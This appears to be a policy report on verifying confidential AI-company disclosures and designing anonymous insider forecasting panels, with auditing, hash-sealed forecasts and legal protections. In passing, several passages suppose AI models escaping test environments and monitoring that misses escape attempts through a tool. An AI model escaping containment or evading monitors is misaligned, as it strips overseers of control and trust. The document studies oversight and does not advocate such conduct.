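- On 30 November, Anthropic published a separate theoretical result about newer encryption standards. Independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*.
- On 2 December, the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat".
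- On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI in which they confirmed the discoveries and said they had promptly reported them to the government. They had also consulted it on what to disclose and when.

The companies said they were withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. Neither they nor the government have named the affected standards. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that outsiders don't even know whether the findings only weaken those standards or break them completely.

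| What the companies told the public | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
| They found weaknesses in encryption now in use | No, though the government confirms receiving the findings |
| They made the discoveries separately | No |
| They reported them promptly | No, because neither side has given dates |
| The findings don't affect the newer standards | Only partly, since experts can study the standards but not the findings |
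| The public faces no immediate threat | No |
| They will move their own systems to newer encryption by mid-2027 | Partly, since anyone can see what encryption a website offers |

The government's reassurance is not fully independent of the companies' own, because officials wrote that they had made their assessment "in consultation with these technology companies". But the NSA has its own codebreakers, who are better placed than almost anyone to notice a false or exaggerated claim, although the public has to trust that they looked for one.

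Outsiders can judge Anthropic's published work much more easily. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which Anthropic released in July, describes two other findings that didn't affect any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that when an attack works in full, anyone can check it by running the code. A smaller improvement is harder to verify. A computer-checked proof helps, but experts may still have to make sure that it proves the right thing. Anthropic sensibly withheld the findings that might pose a threat, but this leaves outsiders with the least evidence about the most serious cases.

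The most useful judgement in this story reached the public through a journalist, VandeHei, who reports that the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Neither official statement contains this estimate, and VandeHei doesn't identify who made it. An assessor would want to know how much computing power the companies meant, how confident the researchers were and whether any of them disagreed.

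The reports also conflict on what the government asked for in return. VandeHei writes that the administration asked the companies to pause this research and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, writes that the NSA has since disputed such reports. The companies' statement doesn't mention a pause.

### Reasons for secrecy, and replies

The companies' best reason for secrecy about the encryption weaknesses is that details could help attackers. Critics object that the companies disclosed so little that people imagined the worst, though few want them to publish instructions for an attack. Johnson describes online fears that banks and much of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Caputo and colleagues report that cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares soared.

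Officials also wanted to avoid a panic, and one told Caputo and colleagues that people "don't need to hoard food". But the government's messages were confusing. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption on the same day it ruled out an immediate and widespread threat. Both messages can be right, since replacing encryption takes years, but the public could not easily see this without knowing what the companies had found.

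Commercial secrets and competition law are also reasons for confidentiality. The Frontier Model Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect members' intellectual property and keep them within antitrust law. The right to warn letter had already answered such arguments by saying that companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that at the time they had only weak obligations to share what they know with governments and none to share it with civil society. California and the EU have since strengthened the obligations to governments, but civil society still depends mostly on what companies publish.

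A company's financial interests can also influence when it discloses something. According to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026), Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November. This was about two weeks before the government revealed that companies had found the weaknesses. Nothing suggests that the listing affected the timing of the disclosure, which the government had a say in, but outsiders can't rule it out while the dates of the discoveries are secret.

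The Forum also argues that companies will share less if they fear fines or lawsuits. Governments could copy the nuclear industry's split between private analysis and compulsory event reports, provided they defined near misses clearly enough for AI companies to know which to report.

### Government evaluators inside companies

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would give the government a more direct view of AI companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that it would place government evaluators inside them and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A new regulator in the Commerce Department could block dangerous models. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start even if Congress passed it.

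An evaluator who worked in the company's offices could read test results before managers summarised them and learn about shelved models and blocked escape attempts. They could also ask engineers what they thought of the tests they ran, which no existing reporting duty provides for. But colleagues would probably notice who talked to the evaluator, so an engineer with unvested shares might be as guarded with the evaluator as in any other meeting, unless the evaluator regularly spoke to everyone on the team.

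## How can a confidential assessment still be held to account?

Readers of a confidential assessment can still hold the organiser to account for its procedure and check the forecasts against events. This works only if the organiser commits to its methods before it sees the answers and lets someone independent examine the material behind the published summary.

### Separating names from answers

Readers need some assurance that a panel's "insiders" really work at AI companies. An independent body that holds the panellists' identities, such as a law firm, can provide it without seeing any answers. It checks each person's proof of employment, asks about shares, funding and other conflicts of interest, and gives them a random code. The panellist enters the code on a survey site run by a different organisation. The analysts can see that the person with code 7315 is an insider who owns company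 shares, but not who that person is.

If the keeper records who received which code, the panel is confidential but not anonymous, because the keeper and the analysts could together link names to answers. To prevent this, the keeper can let each verified insider draw a code from a shuffled pile of sealed envelopes. Only the person who drew a code then knows whose it is, and they can use it again in later rounds. But the keeper can't cancel the code of someone who turns out to have lied about their job.

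Organisers have already used simpler versions of this. Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues (2024), in *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, quote a medical panel whose administrator knew who had replied but told neither the panel's leaders nor its other members. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* describes a letter about military uses of AI, signed by more than 450 verified current employees of the two companies. About half withheld their names.

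### Rules that readers can check

Before inviting anyone, the organiser should publish who is funding the panel, the exact questions, and how it will choose members and combine their answers. Otherwise it could invite people it expects to agree with it, or quietly drop a question whose answers displease a funder. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) advises organisers of meetings between American and Chinese experts to look for non-partisan funding, so that neither side suspects bias. A panel that judges AI companies has a similar reason to refuse their money.

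ACCORD, the guideline that Logullo and colleagues explain, is a checklist for reporting Delphi panels and similar exercises in health research. Researchers who follow it state whether they used anonymity, whom it covered at each step and how they guaranteed it. The organiser of an insider panel could give the same information in a table like this one.

| Who | What they can't see | What prevents it |
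|---|---|---|
| Other panellists | Who wrote which comment | An editor removes identifying details |
| Analysts | Names | They receive only codes |
| Keeper of identities | Answers | Another organisation runs the survey site |
| Auditor | Who has which code | Nobody recorded it |
| Employers | Anything unpublished | Panellists don't use work email or company devices |

ACCORD also includes items on whether the organisers voted, what incentives they offered and where they departed from their plan. This information helps readers judge a panel, but the organisers of a badly designed panel could still report every item correctly. Logullo and colleagues say ACCORD is not a tool for rating quality.

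### Disagreement on the record

The organiser should publish insiders' and outsiders' results separately, because a combined average could hide a disagreement between the groups. Separate results also let readers set aside the answers of a group they distrust.

A declaration of consensus can also hide disagreement within a group. One of ACCORD's examples is a medical study that required 70% of panellists to agree and fewer than 15% to disagree. On a panel of 60 insiders, that rule would allow the organiser to declare a consensus over the objections of up to eight people. The organiser should therefore publish the number of dissenters and let them summarise their reasons themselves, in a text that an editor can check for identifying details.

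### An auditor who can see the record

Readers can't tell whether the organiser summarised hundreds of unpublished comments fairly. An auditor can compare a sample of the originals with the published versions, and ask the keeper for evidence that a few panellists exist and work where they say they do.

Checking a random sample is more likely to catch widespread distortion than a single important change. Suppose the auditor checks 40 of 240 comments at random. If the organiser distorted 12 of the 240, the auditor has about an 89% chance of finding at least one. If the organiser distorted only the comment describing a failed safety test, the chance of finding it is 17%. The auditor should therefore read every comment from panellists whose estimates were far from the median, and sample the rest.

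The organiser usually pays the auditor, who may feel pressure to be lenient in the hope of being hired again next year. A funder could reduce this pressure by choosing the auditor itself and publishing the auditor's full opinion, even if it is critical.

### Sealed forecasts

An organiser who keeps the answers private for two years could change them once events have made some look foolish. A cryptographic hash makes such a change detectable. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. Even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different fingerprint. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the fingerprint of "1" begins 6b86b273 and that of "2" begins d4735e3a. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its fingerprint or to find two files that share one.

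1. The organiser puts the answers in a file and adds a long random secret.
2. It publishes the file's fingerprint somewhere that fixes the date, such as a newspaper.
3. Two years later it publishes the file, including the secret.
4. Anyone can compute the fingerprint again and compare it with the one in the newspaper.

Without the secret, outsiders could work out short answers by guessing. A file containing a single whole-number percentage has only 101 possible contents, so anyone can compute the fingerprint of each and look for a match. A file with five such answers has about 10.5 billion possible contents, which a good graphics card can try in seconds. Adding a random 256-bit secret multiplies the possibilities by about 10⁷⁷, far too many for any computer to try.

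A matching fingerprint proves that nobody has changed the file since the organiser sealed it, but not that the file was correct when it was sealed. The auditor can check that by comparing the sealed file with the survey site's records. This is safer than giving panellists individual fingerprints and secrets to check their own answers, because a manager could demand to see an employee's secret and use it to confirm how they had answered.

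The organiser could also cheat by sealing one forecast of disaster and another of calm, then opening only the one that came true. To rule this out, it has to announce in advance how many files it will seal and promise to open them all. The auditor should keep a copy of each secret in case the organiser claims to have lost one.

Seals that must last for years also depend on the hash function staying secure. According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the encryption weaknesses they disclosed in December 2026 don't affect the US government's new "post-quantum" standards. One of those standards is built from hash functions such as SHA-256, which is somewhat reassuring. A cautious organiser could publish fingerprints from two unrelated hash functions and leave a paper copy with the auditor.

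### A panel from start to finish

Suppose a university wants to run a yearly panel of 60 insiders and 60 outsiders. Recruiting the insiders may be the hardest part. If they accepted as rarely as the researchers whom Field and colleagues invited to interviews in 2025, the university would have to invite nearly 440 insiders. In one of ACCORD's medical examples, 36 of 96 experts answered the first round. At that rate, the university would have to invite 160.

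1. In January, the university publishes its rules and 24 questions. Twenty are about the next two years, such as whether any of five named companies will report that a model got out of a test environment. The other four are about the longer term. Ten people who won't join the panel test the wording.
2. In February, the keeper verifies the panellists and lets them draw their codes.
3. In March, each panellist privately answers all 24 questions and gives reasons for two of the answers.
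4. In April, an editor removes identifying details and trade secrets from the 240 comments. The university sends them to everyone without averages and without saying which came from insiders.
5. In May, the panellists privately revise their estimates.
6. In June, the auditor checks the record, and the university seals the answers and publishes its report.
7. Two years later, the university opens the file and scores the forecasts.

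The results for the question about test environments might look like this. The last two rows give Brier scores for each group's final average, where lower is better.

| | Insiders | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Average in March | 38% | 20% |
| Average in May | 41% | 29% |
| Score if a company reports an escape | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Score if none does | 0.17 | 0.08 |

With 60 people in each group and a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 9 points. The 18-point gap in March is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, if the panellists are a fair sample. By May the outsiders had moved halfway to where the insiders started. They saw no averages and didn't know who wrote the comments, so the content of the comments probably persuaded them, although that doesn't make the comments right. One outcome isn't enough to show which group judges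 better, but scoring 20 questions a year would gradually build a record.

| When | What the university publishes |
|---|---|
| At once | Rules, questions and funders; numbers invited and taking part; each group's median and middle half in both rounds; edited reasons and dissents; the auditor's opinion; the fingerprint |
| After two years | Every estimate in the sealed file, the random secret and both groups' scores |
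| Never | Insiders' names, codes, individual employers and original comments |

The delay protects panellists with unusual views. A manager who sees a single insider estimate of 95% in the week of a launch has more reason to look for its author than they would two years later. Someone might also recognise a panellist from their whole set of answers, so the sealed file lists the estimates for each question in a new random order. This means readers can check the groups' scores but not individual scores, which the analysts send privately to each panellist.

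Outsiders usually have less to lose by being identified, so the university can publish the names of those who agree. Guest and colleagues suggest naming only some participants as a compromise, because secrecy about who attends helps people speak freely but can make an event less credible.

The keeper destroys the list of names once the auditor has finished. Panellists who return the next year prove their employment again and reuse their old codes. But if someone complains later that an insider was an impostor, nobody will be able to investigate.

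### Private interviews and public hearings

In August 2026, Field proposed that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, run a standing programme of anonymised interviews with researchers at the leading companies. Officials would learn what researchers observe and expect, separately from what their companies say in public. Field also proposed public hearings on AI that improves itself, at which chief executives and senior researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI would have to testify under oath.

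The interviews would be better for finding out what people privately believe. If CAISI asked the same people the same questions every three months, it might notice their concern rising before anything became public. But if different people took part each time, the average level of concern could change without anyone changing their mind. Field's brief proposal doesn't say who would hold the names or whether other agencies could obtain the transcripts, which an engineer would want to know before agreeing to talk.

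An oath works best for facts. A chief executive who testifies that no model has escaped from a test environment since January risks prosecution if records show they knew otherwise. But a prosecutor would find it very hard to prove that an executive who called the risk "low" privately thought it was 20%. A senior researcher testifying beside their employer's lawyers is also unlikely to volunteer doubts, although a legal order to testify gives them a good excuse for answering a direct question.

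The two proposals would work better together than alone. If several interviewees said that companies had cut safety tests short, a committee could ask every company how many tests it had ended early and why. It should ask all of them, because asking only one could reveal to that company that someone on its staff had talked. The interviews would then lead to answers that companies can be held to, without quoting any interviewee.

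### Coached and planted panellists

Companies could tell their staff what to say. When two business professors interviewed staff at the software company Netscape in the 1990s, a Netscape official was in the room. The professors also showed management the quotes they planned to use before showing them to the people quoted, so staff had good reason to be careful. A panellist who answers alone on a personal device can ignore a manager's instructions, and the manager can't find out as long as the panellist has no way to prove how they answered.

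A company could also get loyal employees onto the panel. If six people on a panel of 60 insiders are plants who answer 0%, and the other 54 average 30%, the overall average falls only to 27%. The plants could do more damage through their comments, which everyone on the panel reads.

Choosing panellists at random helps less if most people decline. Suppose 20 of the 400 eligible staff at one company are plants, and the organiser invites all 400 and draws 15 panellists from those who accept. If everyone accepted, the panel would include fewer than one plant on average. But if every plant accepts and only 14% of the others do, about four of the 15 panellists will be plants. The organiser could try to detect them by looking for comments with similar wording, but colleagues who honestly agree may also write similar things.

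### Courts

Courts can override a promise of confidentiality. Boston College's Belfast Project interviewed former members of paramilitary groups in Northern Ireland, who expected the college to keep their interviews secret until their deaths. According to the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for the Boston area, the project identified interviewees by codes, and only two people were to have access to the key. The US government then demanded interviews for British police investigating a murder.

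The project's researchers argued that the Constitution protected their sources, but the court disagreed. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the judges relied on a 1972 ruling that even journalists can't refuse to tell a grand jury about crimes they have witnessed. In a later case, the court ordered the college to release 11 interviews. The committee also notes that state laws protecting reporters' sources generally don't cover academics and wouldn't have applied in a federal court anyway.

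In its agreement with the project's director, the college had promised confidentiality only as far as American law allowed. The forms given to interviewees left out that condition, so the interviewees who signed them may have spoken more freely than if they had known the risk.

In 1998, the same appeals court refused to give Microsoft the Netscape researchers' recordings, which Microsoft wanted for its defense in an antitrust case. The court refused partly because Microsoft could have questioned the Netscape staff directly. It also thought that handing over the recordings would discourage people in industry from talking to researchers. An AI company suing over a leak might have a stronger case than Microsoft if it had no other way to identify the leaker. *Who's Quashing Who?* (2014) points out that the court never listed which factors judges should weigh, which could lead to inconsistent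 decisions.

If an organiser never records which code belongs to which name, it can't hand that information over. It can also delete the list of names and the original comments on a schedule that it announces in advance. It shouldn't wait for a subpoena, because destroying records after a court has demanded them can be a crime. Congress could also protect the records by law, as it did for hospitals' reports to patient safety organisations.

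### Trade secrets and misconduct

Panellists may reveal trade secrets when they explain their estimates. Guest and colleagues recommend rules against sharing technical specifics, partly because companies may otherwise stop their staff from taking part. If an engineer writes that the company's monitoring misses escape attempts made through a particular tool, the editor might change this to "monitoring misses some attempts that involve outside software". Competitors and attackers would learn less from the new version. But the engineer may already have broken a contract by sending the original, so the form should ask for general reasons from the start.

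Critics can also object that confidentiality shelters misconduct. A panellist might report that their company hid a serious incident from a regulator, when the organiser has already promised not to identify the panellist. The invitation should therefore explain that the panel is no substitute for whistleblowing, direct people to the proper authority and list any exceptions to the promise, such as an immediate danger to life. The company's legal duty to report incidents still applies even if an employee has told the panel about one.

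### A government host

Staff may be less frank with an agency that could delay their company's products. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models out of service for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because of officials' concerns. An engineer who tells a CAISI interviewer that the next model is dangerous might expect something similar, which could hurt their colleagues and the value of their own shares. Engineers who need a visa may have further reason to be careful.

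Aviation officials solved a similar problem by having NASA, rather than the regulator, collect pilots' reports. CAISI tests companies' models, so engineers may see it as more like the regulator than like NASA. A university could run the interviews and give CAISI only the published results, but it might not be able to keep the interviews confidential, since courts ordered Boston College to hand over interviews from its Belfast Project.

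### What organisers have tried

People have used most of these safeguards somewhere, but seldom with insiders at AI companies.

| Safeguard | Where people have used it | What nobody seems to have tested |
|---|---|---|
| An administrator who hides identities | Medical Delphi panels | Whether AI insiders would trust one |
| Verified but unnamed participants | The Google and OpenAI staff letter | Whether it works for detailed risk estimates |
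| Reasons exchanged between private estimates | The Great Barrier Reef study and others | The effect on people whose careers are at stake |
| Results split by type of employer | Field and colleagues' interviews | A comparison with enough insiders to be reliable |
| Sealed forecasts | Individuals' predictions online | Use by a panel of AI insiders |
| An auditor with access to the raw record | Company accounts | Whether it makes readers trust an expert panel |
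| Standing government interviews with AI researchers | Only proposed | Everything |

The exchange of reasons is the only safeguard in the table with good evidence about accuracy, and that evidence is mixed. For the others, we know only that people can carry them out.

The university could test one of them while running its panel. Half of the insiders could draw their codes from sealed envelopes while the keeper recorded the other half's codes on a list, and everyone would know which group they were in. With 30 people in each half, the test would clearly show a difference between the groups' average estimates only if it was about 13 points or more. If the university recruited new insiders each year, three years of results would reduce that to about 7 points.
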